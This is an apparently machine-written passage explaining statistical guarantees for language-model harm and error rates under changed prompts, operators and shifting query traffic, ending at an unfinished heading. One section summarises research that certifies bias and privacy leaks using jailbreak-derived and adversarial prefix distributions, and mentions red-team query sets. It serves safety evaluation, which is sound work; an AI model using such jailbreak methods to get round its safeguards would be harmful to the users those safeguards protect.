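After changing the system prompt, the operator can calibrate again, often with the same queries, because a new prompt doesn't make them less representative of the traffic. The operator runs them under the new prompt, scores the new replies and computes a new bound. The new bound is valid if whoever wrote the new prompt did not use the earlier calibration results. Otherwise the operator needs fresh queries or a correction for prompts written after seeing results.

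Recalibrating on multiple-choice questions takes only computing time, because the answer key still applies. Recalibrating for harm also requires people or a judge to rate the model's new replies, because the old ratings apply to replies it no longer gives.

As Salem and colleagues say, a few hundred labelled examples are enough to recalibrate for their target of 10%, which a sample of 29 answers with no errors can certify. Targets of 1% or 0.1% require the much larger samples given earlier, every time the prompt changes.

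A small sample also makes the system less useful. In another experiment, Salem and colleagues recalibrated Llama 3.1 8B for ARC after changing the question set rather than the prompt. With 25 new examples, the system could not answer any questions, because even 25 correct answers give an upper bound of 11.3% on the error rate. It answered 28% of questions with 50 examples, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

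Even with plenty of data, recalibration restores the guarantee by making the system more cautious. It does not improve the model. Under the reasoning template, the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. When Hu and Su recalibrated on questions that came with the misleading conversation, coverage returned to 90%, but their sets usually contained several options. If the system acts only when a set has a single option and otherwise asks a person, it acts alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the conversation appeared.

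Some edits are so small that the operator may hope to keep the old certificate. For a yes-or-no loss that depends only on the query and the reply, there is a simple way to check:

new risk ≤ old risk + share of queries on which the reply changes

A query can become a new failure only if its reply changes. Suppose a guardrail answers BLOCK or ALLOW, and rewording its system prompt changes none of its answers on 300 random attacks. Then the share of changed answers is at most 1.0% at 95% confidence, so the missed-attack rate has risen by at most one percentage point. The chance that the combined guarantee is wrong is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the old certificate and the new check. This check is useless for a chatbot, because its replies will nearly always differ in some word.

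The old data alone poorly predict how much the risk will change. Hu and Su compared six models in each of two sets of runs. A model's confidence and accuracy when it answered alone were only weakly correlated with its coverage under pressure, with rank correlations of −0.20 and 0.37. The share of questions on which the model switched its answer was much more strongly correlated with coverage, at −0.89 and −0.71.

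Changing a model's system prompt can also invalidate the certificate of a judge that classifies its replies, even if the judge itself is unchanged. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often a safety judge misclassifies another model's replies. The bound assumes that the judged model's weights, sampling method, system prompt and traffic stay the same between certification and deployment. A new prompt leads to different replies, which the judge may classify less accurately. An operator who uses a judge to filter a chatbot's replies therefore has to recompute both the judge's error bound and the chatbot's harm rate after changing the prompt.

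### Nineteen operators and a twentieth

A company with thousands of operators cannot calibrate every prompt they write. It could instead treat each operator as one observation and use a sample of operators to draw conclusions about the next one.

Suppose the company draws 20 operators at random from its customers and measures the harm rate of the first 19, each on the same number of queries from that operator's own traffic and with the same judge. Before any measurement, every order of the 20 is equally likely. The twentieth is therefore no more likely than any other to have the highest measured rate, and its chance of exceeding all the others is at most 1 in 20. Ties only reduce that chance. For K measured operators,

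P(the next operator's measured rate exceeds all K) ≤ 1/(K + 1)

The company needs a sample of at least 19 operators to guarantee at most a 5% chance that a new operator's rate exceeds the limit, and at least 99 to guarantee 1%. At these minimum sizes, the limit is the highest rate in the sample, so one careless operator can make it too high to be useful. A larger sample helps because the chance that a new operator's rate exceeds the k-th highest of K sampled rates is at most k/(K + 1). With 99 operators, the company can use the fifth-highest rate as the limit and still guarantee 5%.

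The argument holds only if the measurements are alike. Suppose every operator has a true harm rate of 1%, and the company measures 19 of them on 10,000 queries each but the twentieth on only 100. The first 19 measured rates will almost certainly all be below 2%. The twentieth has about a 26% chance of being 2% or more, purely because its sample is small.

The argument also extends from measured rates to true ones. If the company computes an upper confidence bound for each of the 19 operators, each with failure probability delta, the twentieth operator's true rate exceeds all 19 bounds with probability at most 1/20 + delta, or 6% when delta is 0.01. The twentieth operator has the highest true rate of the 20 with probability at most 1/20. Otherwise, its rate can exceed all the bounds only if the bound for the worst of the 19 has failed. Which operator is worst doesn't depend on the calibration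 replies, so the company needs no correction for computing 19 bounds.

Operators can choose every word of their prompts deliberately, because the only random step is the draw that decides which operators the company measures and which one comes next.

That draw can easily be unrepresentative. If the company measures 19 customers whose prompts its own staff helped to write, these may be its safest customers, and nearly any other customer could be less safe than all 19. The company also can't learn much from a random sample of banks and shops about the first customer to build a companion app for lonely teenagers. A sample of January's customers represents those who join in June only if the new customers resemble the old ones.

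Publishing the test queries and the 19 results can also break exchangeability, because only a later operator can react to them. An operator who has read them can tune a prompt to those queries, which lowers the measured rate without making users safer. Another may see that the highest published rate is 2% and relax a strict prompt until its rate is close to that.

The company also has to identify the right exchangeable units, which are the agencies if it chooses a few at random and measures all of their clients. With nineteen prompts from three agencies, the probability that the next agency's clients exceed the limit could be as high as 1 in 4, not 1 in 20.

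### Why the replies cannot be pooled

Replies from the same operator share a system prompt, so 1,000 replies from each of 19 operators should not be treated as 19,000 independent replies. Suppose 5% of operators have prompts that lead to harm on half of all queries, and the rest have prompts that never do. The chance that a sample of 19 operators includes none of the harmful ones is 0.95^19, or about 38%. Treating the replies as independent would then give an upper bound of 0.016% on the rate of harm, but the true rate for a random query to a random operator is 2.5%, about 160 times the bound.

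Statisticians have studied this problem for data grouped by patient, classroom or other unit. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) call data hierarchically exchangeable if the joint distribution stays the same when the groups are shuffled and when the observations within any group are shuffled. They point out that this is not enough for ordinary conformal prediction, because pupils from the same classroom may resemble one another more than pupils from different classrooms.

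Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, offer the simple solution of drawing one observation at random from each group. If the groups are independent draws from one population, so are these observations. For example, if we draw one reply from each of 299 random operators and all are harmless, the upper bound on the harm rate for a random query to a random operator is 1%. This discards the other replies, so Dunn and colleagues also propose repeating the draw many times and combining the results. They can prove only that the error rate is then at most twice the permitted level, but in practice it stays close to that level.

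Lee and colleagues use all the observations at once. Their method gives each of K groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among the group's observations. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the worst possible score, to represent the unseen group. For toxicity, the method produces a level such that the first reply from a new operator scores at or below it with probability at least 1 − alpha. With 19 operators and an alpha of 5%, this level is the highest toxicity score in the sample.

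The same weighting works for the filter threshold in conformal risk control. Write r₁(t) for the first operator's average loss at threshold t, and so on. The company chooses the highest t that satisfies

(r₁(t) + … + r_K(t) + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ alpha

This is the earlier rule with operators instead of replies. With 19 operators, the added 1 alone contributes 5%, however many replies each operator supplies. A target of 1% needs at least 99 operators, and with exactly 99 the filter must release no harmful calibration replies.

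Every operator counts equally here, regardless of traffic. Suppose 99 operators with a harm rate of zero share half of all queries, and one operator with a harm rate of 10% receives the other half. The average harm rate across operators is 0.1%, but 5% of all replies are harmful. A company concerned about its users rather than its customers would have to sample operators in proportion to their traffic.

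### A random operator or this one

The 1 in 20 is an average over operators, so a particular operator's chance of exceeding the limit may not be 5%. An operator whose prompt tells the model to play a violent criminal has good reason to expect a higher rate of harmful outputs than most other operators. The guarantee can still hold, because such operators may be rare.

A guarantee that holds on average across operators cannot, in general, be turned into one that holds for each operator. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that when feature values never repeat, a distribution-free interval for a real-valued outcome must be infinitely wide if it has to hold for every feature value separately. Prompts come close to this case because two operators rarely write the same text. Since toxicity scores have a maximum of 1, the corresponding bound for them would be 1.

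Dunn and colleagues distinguish predicting an observation on a new subject from predicting the next observation on a subject already in the data. For the second task, it is valid to use that subject's data alone. An operator can do the same by sampling replies under its own prompt. If it samples 299 replies and all are harmless, they bound its harm rate at 1%. This is far less work than recruiting 99 other operators, and it bounds the rate the operator wants to know.

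Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, combine the two kinds of data for a new group with only a few observations. The difficulty is that a group with, say, 100 observations so far is not exchangeable with groups that are already complete. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the reference groups that have more observations than the new one.
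2. Pick one of these at random, assign its size to the new group, and remove it from the reference data.
3. In every remaining group, use a number of observations equal to half of the new group's sample to adapt the score to that group.
4. Calibrate on the other observations, and give the new group's missing ones the worst possible score.

The new operator's early replies help mainly by improving the score. With 20 reference operators and 1,000 replies from each, adding 100 replies from the new operator lowers the weight on the worst score only from 4.8% to 4.7%. The guarantee still averages over groups. By contrast, if the new operator's 100 replies are all harmless, the exact bound limits that operator's own harm rate to 3.0% without using anyone else's data.

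Mallick and colleagues also assume that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. This is doubtful for operators, because a large company with a lot of traffic may well employ people to make its prompt safer. Lee and colleagues' method allows the two to be related. Mallick and colleagues tested their method on simulations and on income data from the American Community Survey, not on language models.

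An average over operators is still useful to a model developer or a regulator who wants to know how customers' prompts behave in general but cannot test each one.

### Certifying a specified distribution of prompts

A developer can write down a distribution of prompts and have a computer draw from it instead of sampling real operators. The draws are then i.i.d. by construction, so the exact binomial bound applies.

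*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for social bias. The method starts with a fixed set of queries that differ only in the demographic group they mention. A program draws a random prefix and places it before each query, and a bias detector checks whether the model treats the groups differently. Repeating this with independent prefixes gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of an unbiased set of replies. The prefixes go before the user's query, not in the system prompt, but the calculation would be the same for system prompts.

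The experiments use three distributions of prefixes. The simplest consists of random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The second starts with a main jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training, then inserts random pieces of several other jailbreaks between its parts and replaces some tokens at random. The third adds random noise to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model, which requires an open model. The two distributions based on jailbreaks took little compute to sample and often produced biased replies from leading models of the time. Larger models were not consistently fairer.

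In later work from the same group, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a programming language called *Lumos*. It represents possible scenarios as a graph, samples random parts of the graph and turns them into text or images. The researchers argue that developers who improvise scripts have to make sure by hand that the statistics are valid, while Lumos produces i.i.d. samples automatically. In one test, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% probability of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial inputs. This lower bound on the harm rate certifies that the model is unsafe in those conditions.

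A developer could build system prompts from one of 20 roles, one of 10 tones and any of 12 optional rules, with each rule included with probability one half. This gives 819,200 possible prompts. If the developer draws 299 of them at random, runs each on one random query and finds no harm, the average harm rate over the whole distribution is at most 1% at 95% confidence.

Any one prompt can have a harm rate far above this average. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most 1% means that no more than 10% of the prompts have a harm rate above 10%, and no more than 2% have one above 50%, but 2% of 819,200 prompts is more than 16,000. Chaudhary and colleagues state the same limit for their bias certificates, which describe a model's average behavior around a given set of queries, not its behavior under the worst prefix.

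Real operators also won't choose prompts at the specified frequencies. If no prompt is more than M times as common among them as in the specified distribution, their average harm rate is at most M times the certified bound. Suppose the medical adviser role has a 5% probability in the specification, but 30% of operators choose it, with everything else as specified. M is then 6, and the bound rises from 1% to 6%. If operators add an instruction that the specification does not contain, M is infinite and there is no bound.

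Deliberate writing therefore matters more here than when a company samples its customers' prompts. Customers write their prompts on purpose, so a random sample includes the effects of deliberate choice, which are missing when a computer combines roles, tones and rules at random. An operator who tries hundreds of these combinations and keeps the one under which the model refuses least often is likely to end up with one of the 16,000.

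## When the new mix of queries is known

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's queries are ordinary and lead to harmful replies 0.1% of the time, while the other 10% are hostile and lead to harmful replies 5% of the time. The overall harm rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, so a certificate that the rate is at most 1% is correct at launch. If 40% of the queries are hostile a few months later, the harm rate rises to 2.06% with the same prompt and model, and the certificate is no longer correct.

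Only the mix of queries has changed, so this is covariate shift. Unlike a change of prompt, it can be corrected by reweighting the calibration queries, and the operator does not have to score any new replies.

### Importance weights and rejection sampling

A query's importance weight, w(x), is its new frequency divided by its old one. In the example, the weight is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, for ordinary queries and 0.4/0.1, or 4, for hostile ones. Multiplying each calibration loss by its query's weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the new harm rate.

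The exact binomial bound can't use weighted replies. Rejection sampling removes the weights by turning the calibration set into an ordinary sample from the new mix. The operator picks a number b at least as large as the largest weight, then keeps each scored reply with probability w(x)/b. With b = 4, every reply to a hostile query stays, and each reply to an ordinary query has a one-in-six chance of staying. Out of 3,500 scored replies, 350 to hostile queries and about 525 to ordinary ones remain, so about 40% of the new sample comes from hostile queries. Any of the earlier bounds then applies to this sample.

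Rejection sampling shrinks the calibration set, which loosens the bound. On average it keeps a fraction 1/b of the set, which is a quarter here. If 18 of the remaining 875 replies are harmful, the upper bound on the new harm rate is 3.0% at 95% confidence. With 3,500 scored replies from the new traffic and the same share of harmful ones, the bound would be 2.5%. Much more data is lost if the calibration set contains few queries of the kind that has become common. If only 1% of the calibration queries had been hostile, their weight would be 40, and only 2.5% of the data would remain.

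An operator can also keep all the data and bound the weighted average directly. But a weighted loss can be as large as b, so the margin in the simple Hoeffding bound grows by a factor of b, compared with √b for rejection sampling. The margin in Aldirawi and colleagues' bound for weighted risk also grows linearly with the largest weight. They note that capping large weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. In the example, capping the hostile weight at 2 would let rejection sampling keep 40% of the data, but only a quarter of that sample would be hostile, and its expected harm rate would be 1.3% instead of 2.06%.

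### Prompt Risk Control's algorithm for shifted traffic

Operators rarely have a list of query types with known frequencies. Zollo and colleagues extend Prompt Risk Control to an operator who has scored replies to old queries and an unscored sample of new ones. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the new queries from the old ones, and convert its output into a weight for each query.
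2. Compute an interval for each weight, so that all the intervals contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − delta_w.
3. Apply rejection sampling to the scored replies, using the midpoint of each interval as the weight.
4. Compute an upper curve for the quantile function from the replies that remain, with failure probability delta.
5. Loosen the curve to allow for errors in the weights.

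The classifier works because the odds it assigns to a query being new are proportional to the query's weight. If the old and new samples are the same size, the odds equal the weight. A hostile query in the example then has a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, of being new, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and a weight of 4. If the samples differ in size, the operator gets the weight by multiplying the odds by the number of old queries divided by the number of new ones.

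The final bound fails with probability at most delta + delta_w. The weights depend only on the queries, so the same set of intervals applies to every prompt, and an operator with several candidate prompts needs to divide delta among them but not delta_w.

The first three steps come from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021), which obtains the intervals by assuming that the distributions of old and new queries are smooth. Some such assumption is necessary. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, show that when the shift is unknown, prediction sets with a finite-sample guarantee are uninformative. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a similar result for when both the weights and the way outcomes depend on the inputs are unknown. Both papers instead give guarantees that hold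 only in the limit as the sample grows.

The same difficulty applies to a harm rate. Suppose no query occurs twice, and half of all possible queries lead to harm, scattered so irregularly that no classifier could learn which ones. The new traffic might include all queries or only the harmful half. An unscored sample would look the same in both cases, but the harm rate would be 50% in one and 100% in the other. Assuming smoothness rules this out, but the operator cannot confirm that assumption from the data, so the resulting bound is not strictly distribution-free unless the operator can sort queries into a few known types and count them.

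### The correction for errors in the weights

Let F(x) again be the share of future replies with a loss of at most x, and let L(x) be the lower bound on that share computed from the replies that survive rejection sampling. If ε is the width of the widest weight interval, and ε is below 1, the corrected lower bound is

L(x) − ε/(1 − ε)

In both the preprint and the conference version, Zollo and colleagues give the lower bound as the minimum of this expression and zero. A lower bound that is never positive would be useless, so they almost certainly meant the maximum, which only keeps the bound from going negative. The proof supports that reading, and it would also allow a smaller correction, ε/(2 − ε), because the midpoint of an interval is never more than ε/2 from the true weight.

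As printed, the correction requires narrow weight intervals to bound tail risk. Bounding the loss at quantile level β requires the corrected lower bound to reach β. Since L(x) cannot exceed 1, ε/(1 − ε) can be at most 1 − β. Every weight interval therefore has to be narrower than 0.33 for the median, and narrower than 0.07 for the 92.5% quantile in the chatbot experiment.

For a yes-or-no loss, the correction adds ε/(1 − ε) to the bound on the harm rate. To keep that addition under one percentage point in the opening example, the operator would have to know that the hostile weight lies between about 3.995 and 4.005. Estimating the weight that precisely would take roughly 25 million queries from each period, even if every query were correctly sorted as ordinary or hostile.

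Taking the worst case among only the plausible weights gives a much tighter bound. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), which covers changes in the mix of a finite number of labels, chooses a threshold that is valid for every set of weights within the intervals. Suppose the operator sorts 1,000 new queries and finds 400 hostile ones. The hostile share is then at most 42.6% with 95% confidence. If the harm rates within the two types are 0.1% and 5%, the overall rate at that share is 2.19%, slightly above the 2.06% at a share of 40%.

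### From ordinary queries to red-team queries

Zollo and colleagues tested the algorithm on a change from ordinary to hostile queries. The old data were 40,000 scored examples from the Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset used in their chatbot experiment. The new data were 38,961 unscored queries from Anthropic's Red Team dataset, which people wrote to provoke harmful replies. The model was again Flan-T5-XXL, Detoxify scored toxicity, and they used a single prompt chosen beforehand.

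Zollo and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish the two datasets using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They bounded the median toxicity using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov curve. They set delta and delta_w to 0.05 each, so the bound holds with 90% confidence.

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from the old data, without correction | 0.00078 |
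| Bound from the shift algorithm | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team queries | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was below the measured value, but by only 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference no user could notice. The corrected bound held, but it was more than 18 times the measured value. Zollo and colleagues point out that it is still low enough to certify a limit of 0.025.

Most of the bound's looseness probably comes from the allowance for weight errors. If rejection sampling had left 3,000 replies, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov margin alone would have moved the bound from the sample's 50th percentile to about its 52nd, and toxicity is unlikely to rise eighteenfold between the two.

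A bound on the median also reveals very little about harm. Under a prompt with a median toxicity of 0.00083, as many as 49% of replies could have the maximum toxicity of 1. The main worry with red-team queries is the few that succeed, and the replies to those are in the tail of the toxicity distribution. The experiment does not show whether the algorithm can give a useful bound on the tail, and the limit of 0.07 on the width of the weight intervals suggests that this would be difficult. The experiment also includes only one comparison, which cannot show how often the bound fails.

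With an automatic judge like Detoxify, the operator can more simply run the prompt on a random sample of the new queries and score the replies. With 300 replies, the 165th smallest toxicity score is an upper bound on the median at 95% confidence, and this bound needs no weights or smoothness assumption. Zollo and colleagues designed their method for cases where new replies are hard to score, because people have to do it or because the queries are too objectionable to show to annotators or other models.

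### What has to stay the same

A hospital that summarizes clinical notes, an example from Zollo and colleagues, is a better fit for reweighting. The hospital has old notes from another hospital with human-written summaries, and recent notes of its own without summaries. The share of flu or heat exhaustion cases changes with the season, but a good summary of a given note stays the same. New human summaries would be expensive, while new notes arrive every day.

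The bound fails if the loss on a given type of query changes along with the mix. Suppose hostile users become both more common and more skilled, so that 10% of their queries lead to harm instead of 5%. At a hostile share of 40%, the harm rate is then 4.06%, but the reweighted estimate is still 2.06%. Dividing queries into finer types reduces this problem, and a classifier that reads the whole query can in effect use very fine types. But a classifier that works from embeddings may overlook a detail that affects the model's output, such as a request written in an unusual code.

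The calibration set also has to cover every kind of query in the new traffic. If nobody wrote in Turkish before launch and 2% of queries are now in Turkish, those queries have infinite weight and rejection sampling has no Turkish replies to keep. Without new scores, an operator can only assume that every reply in Turkish is harmful, which adds at most two percentage points to the harm rate. The red-team experiment may have avoided the worst of this problem because its "ordinary" dataset already contained hostile queries, including the one about sabotaging a roller coaster.

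Finally, the unscored queries have to be a random sample of future traffic. The i.i.d. requirement remains, but it now applies to unscored queries, which are easier to collect. Zollo and colleagues say they do not see how anyone could give a useful bound for an arbitrary shift without data from the new traffic. A red team's queries can represent future attacks only if real attackers behave like the red team, and attackers who adapt to the system will not.

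### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also estimates weights with a classifier and embeddings, but discards no data. Its method returns a set of answer options that should include the correct one 90% of the time, so it concerns ordinary errors, not harm.

The method scores each option as one minus the probability the model assigns to it, and keeps the options that score at or below a threshold. Ordinary conformal prediction takes the correct answers in the calibration set, adds one imaginary answer with the worst possible score to represent the new question, and sets the threshold so that 90% of these answers score at or below it. Under covariate shift with known weights, the 90% guarantee still holds if each calibration answer counts in proportion to its weight and the imaginary answer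 receives the new question's weight.

That rule can become useless when the new question is unlike most of the calibration set. Its weight may then be so large that the imaginary answer dominates, and the method has to return every option. Lin and colleagues replace this weight with λ, the largest weight in the calibration set. The threshold is the smallest t that satisfies

(sum of wᵢ over calibration answers with score ≤ t) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + λ) ≥ 1 − alpha

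The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², measures how much information remains after weighting. In the opening example, 1,000 calibration queries have an effective sample size of 500, while rejection sampling would keep about 250 of them. When a few queries carry most of the weight, the effective sample size falls, λ takes up a larger share of the total, and the method returns larger sets.

Replacing the new question's weight weakens the guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a gap, which depends on how much the distribution of scores would change if a calibration answer and the new answer swapped places. The gap is zero for exchangeable data, but for shifted data an operator cannot calculate it without the correct answers to the new questions. The bound also has no delta. Operators can use it to understand when the method should work, but not as a certificate.

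Lin and colleagues ran experiments with 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. This is a severe test because the calibration set contains no questions from the test subject.

Ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs for every model, and for several models it fell short on more than half. The new method raised the median coverage for every model and left far fewer severe shortfalls. It helped most on the pairs where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst and changed little where coverage was already adequate. The sets grew only modestly, so the improvement did not come from returning nearly every option.

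The choice of λ mattered more than the choice of embedding or classifier. Coverage fell short on pairs with a large shift when λ was below the largest weight. Setting λ to two or five times the largest weight barely improved coverage but made the sets grow quickly. Lin and colleagues also caution that a larger set does not make the model itself more reliable.

This method gives tighter results than Prompt Risk Control's algorithm but a weaker guarantee. It suits a system that can offer several answers or pass uncertain cases to a person. A chatbot that replies in free text would need a different score, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work.

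### Separate bounds for separate groups

If the operator knows which types of query may become more or less common, it can prepare for the change before it happens. Write h for the hostile share, and let U₁ and U₂ be upper bounds on the harm rates for ordinary and hostile queries. If both bounds hold, then for every h,

harm rate ≤ (1 − h) × U₁ + h × U₂

Suppose that, of the 3,500 calibration replies, 3 of the 3,150 to ordinary queries and 18 of the 350 to hostile queries are harmful. With a failure probability of 0.025 for each group, the exact upper bounds on the harmful rate are 0.28% for ordinary queries and 8.0% for hostile ones. The overall bound is about 1.1% at a hostile share of 10%, 3.4% at 40%, and 5.7% at 70%. Rejection sampling gave a slightly tighter bound of 3.0% at 40%, but it applies only to that mix. The two group bounds hold together with 95% confidence whatever the mix,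 so the operator can recalculate the overall bound each week as the traffic changes.

An operator who wants one limit that holds for any mix has to certify each group below that limit. For five groups, a 1% limit and a total delta of 0.05, this takes 459 replies per group, none of them harmful, or about 2,300 in all. That is a manageable amount of data, but the prompt has to meet the limit in every group. A prompt with a 5% harm rate on hostile queries will almost certainly fail at 1%, even if hostile queries are very rare.

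Salem and colleagues tested this kind of protection with the system described earlier, which answers science questions or declines to, so their results again concern ordinary errors. They calibrated it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set that was half hard, a third medium and the rest easy. The target was again 10%, with a delta of 0.05.

They first defined difficulty by the same uncertainty score that the system uses to decide whether to answer. This might exaggerate the problem, since a shift toward hard questions is then by definition a shift toward high scores. So they repeated the test using another model's scores to define difficulty. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the target.

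| Model | One threshold, own scores | Separate thresholds, own scores | One threshold, other model's scores | Separate thresholds, other model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Under either definition, a single threshold failed far more often than delta allows, but many of the failures were small. For Qwen3-4B, the average error rate in the 47% column was 9.9%, just under the target, so random variation between trials pushed nearly half of them over it. Separate thresholds reduced the average to 3.4%.

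Calibrating a separate threshold for each group at the full delta does not guarantee that all the groups meet the target at the same time. Salem and colleagues' main method therefore adds a Bonferroni correction. As a fallback, the method also tests any question that fails its own group's threshold against a threshold shared by all groups, which is calibrated on the questions left unanswered under the group thresholds.

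This method answers far fewer questions. On data without a shift, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B, from 70% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 29% to 8% for Gemma 3 4B. But the share of trials above the target also fell, from 11% to 0%, from 9% to 0%, and from 9% to 3%, respectively. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made too many errors for any useful threshold to pass, so the method declined every question.

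Most of the safety gain came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared their group method with a single threshold set to answer the same number of questions, again with the shift toward hard questions. In the group that exceeded the target most often, both methods exceeded it in 1.0% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 1.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The group method did better only for Gemma 3 4B, at 5.4% against 8.6%. The single threshold had an unfair advantage, because an operator would not know how cautious to make it without first running the group method.

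The tested version also uses the same calibration data for the group thresholds and the fallback, which adds an error term to its guarantee. A version that splits the data avoids this term, but the share of the same science questions it answered was 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points lower, depending on the model.

Group bounds protect only against changes in how common each group is. If the hard questions become harder, or hostile users find a more effective attack, the bound for the affected group is no longer guaranteed to hold, whatever the mix.

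## When traffic changes in unknown ways

Reweighting and group bounds help an operator who knows that only the mix of queries will change, but often nobody knows that. New users may arrive with requests that fit no existing group, attackers may find a better method, or the provider may replace the model. The operator then has to measure the new risk on live traffic.

### Sixteen thresholds on new data

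Kotte tested how badly a threshold can fail after such a change, using a system that answers if its confidence score reaches the threshold and declines otherwise. In one task, the system extracts names from text, and the loss grows as it misses or invents more names. In the other, it answers factual questions, and the loss is 1 for any answer that does not match the reference. Both losses measure ordinary errors rather than harm.

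The experiment used six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral families. For names, Kotte calibrated all six on news articles, then applied them to social media posts and to Wikipedia. For questions, Kotte calibrated four of the models on trivia, then applied them to queries people typed into Google. The target in all 16 transfers was an average loss of at most 10% among answered queries.

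The loss exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, often by a large margin. The smallest Qwen model, for example, had an average loss of 52% on the social media posts it answered. In the other two transfers, the system declined nearly every query.

The change of dataset may not be the main cause. The Qwen models already had average losses of 24% to 42% on the news articles, and Kotte's breakdown by task lists no certified threshold at 10% for either names or questions, even without a shift. The thresholds used in the transfers were therefore probably never validly certified, so the transfers are better evidence that some targets cannot be met than that a shift breaks a valid certificate.

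### How many queries must go unanswered

Kotte derives a minimum share of queries that any such system has to decline. Let mu be the average loss if the system answered everything, and let p be the share it does answer. If the answered queries have an average loss of at most alpha, they contribute at most alpha × p to mu. The unanswered ones contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss is above 1. Therefore

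mu ≤ alpha × p + (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

1 − p ≥ (mu − alpha) / (1 − alpha)

With a mu of 24% and an alpha of 10%, the system must decline at least 15.6% of queries. In the 16 transfers, mu was between 40% and 84%, so the minimum was between 33% and 82%. More calibration data or a tighter bound cannot lower this minimum.

A system reaches the minimum only if every query it declines would have had the maximum loss. Suppose the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 25%. The minimum is then one third of queries, but even a system that ranks the queries perfectly by loss has to decline half of them. If the confidence score is unrelated to the errors, the answered queries have the same average loss as the declined ones, and the system has to decline every query.

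For a system prompt without a filter, p is 1. Once the harm rate under that prompt rises above alpha, the certificate is false, and recalculating cannot make it true. The operator has to rewrite the prompt or start withholding replies.

In the earlier example, the harm rate reached 4.06% when hostile queries became more common and more successful. To bring the rate among released replies back to 1%, a filter would have to withhold at least 3.1% of replies. That minimum assumes a perfect judge, and for rare harms the quality of the judge usually matters more than the minimum. A judge that flags 60% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones would withhold 7.2% of all replies and still leave a harm rate of 1.75% among the rest.

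### Adaptive conformal inference

An operator who learns the loss after each reply can keep adjusting the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced this approach for prediction sets, the sets of possible answers described earlier. Their method keeps a working error level, which starts at alpha, and updates it after every prediction:

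new level = old level + γ × (alpha − err)

Here err is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With an alpha of 10% and a γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. The level stops drifting when about one set in ten misses.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions, the share of misses differs from alpha by at most

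(max(alpha, 1 − alpha) + γ) / (γT)

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1. Since its net change is γ times the sum of (alpha − err), the average of err stays close to alpha. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states the further condition that the level is not clipped to a fixed range.

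The guarantee takes effect slowly. With the values above, the bound is 181/T, so after 1,000 predictions the error rate could still be 28%. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,100 predictions. A larger γ shortens this period but makes the sets swing between very large and very small. The method can do much better than the bound. When Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. A fixed level failed badly for one of them, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, in the 2008 financial crisis.

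The guarantee covers only the long-run average error rate. A system could meet a 10% error target by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Errors can also come in bursts, as long as periods with fewer errors offset them. A later version, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also bounds errors over shorter periods, without requiring the user to know the size of the shift.

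The same idea works for a filter that releases a reply if its judge score is below a threshold t. After each query, the operator adds γ × (alpha − L) to t, where L is the loss of whatever the user received and a refusal counts as zero. With an alpha of 1% and a γ of 0.01, one harmful reply lowers t by 0.0099, and 99 harmless ones raise it back. If judge scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator caps t at 1, the average loss after T queries is at most alpha + (1 + γ)/(γT). With these settings, guaranteeing an average of at most 2% takes 10,100 scored queries.

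### A possible sign error

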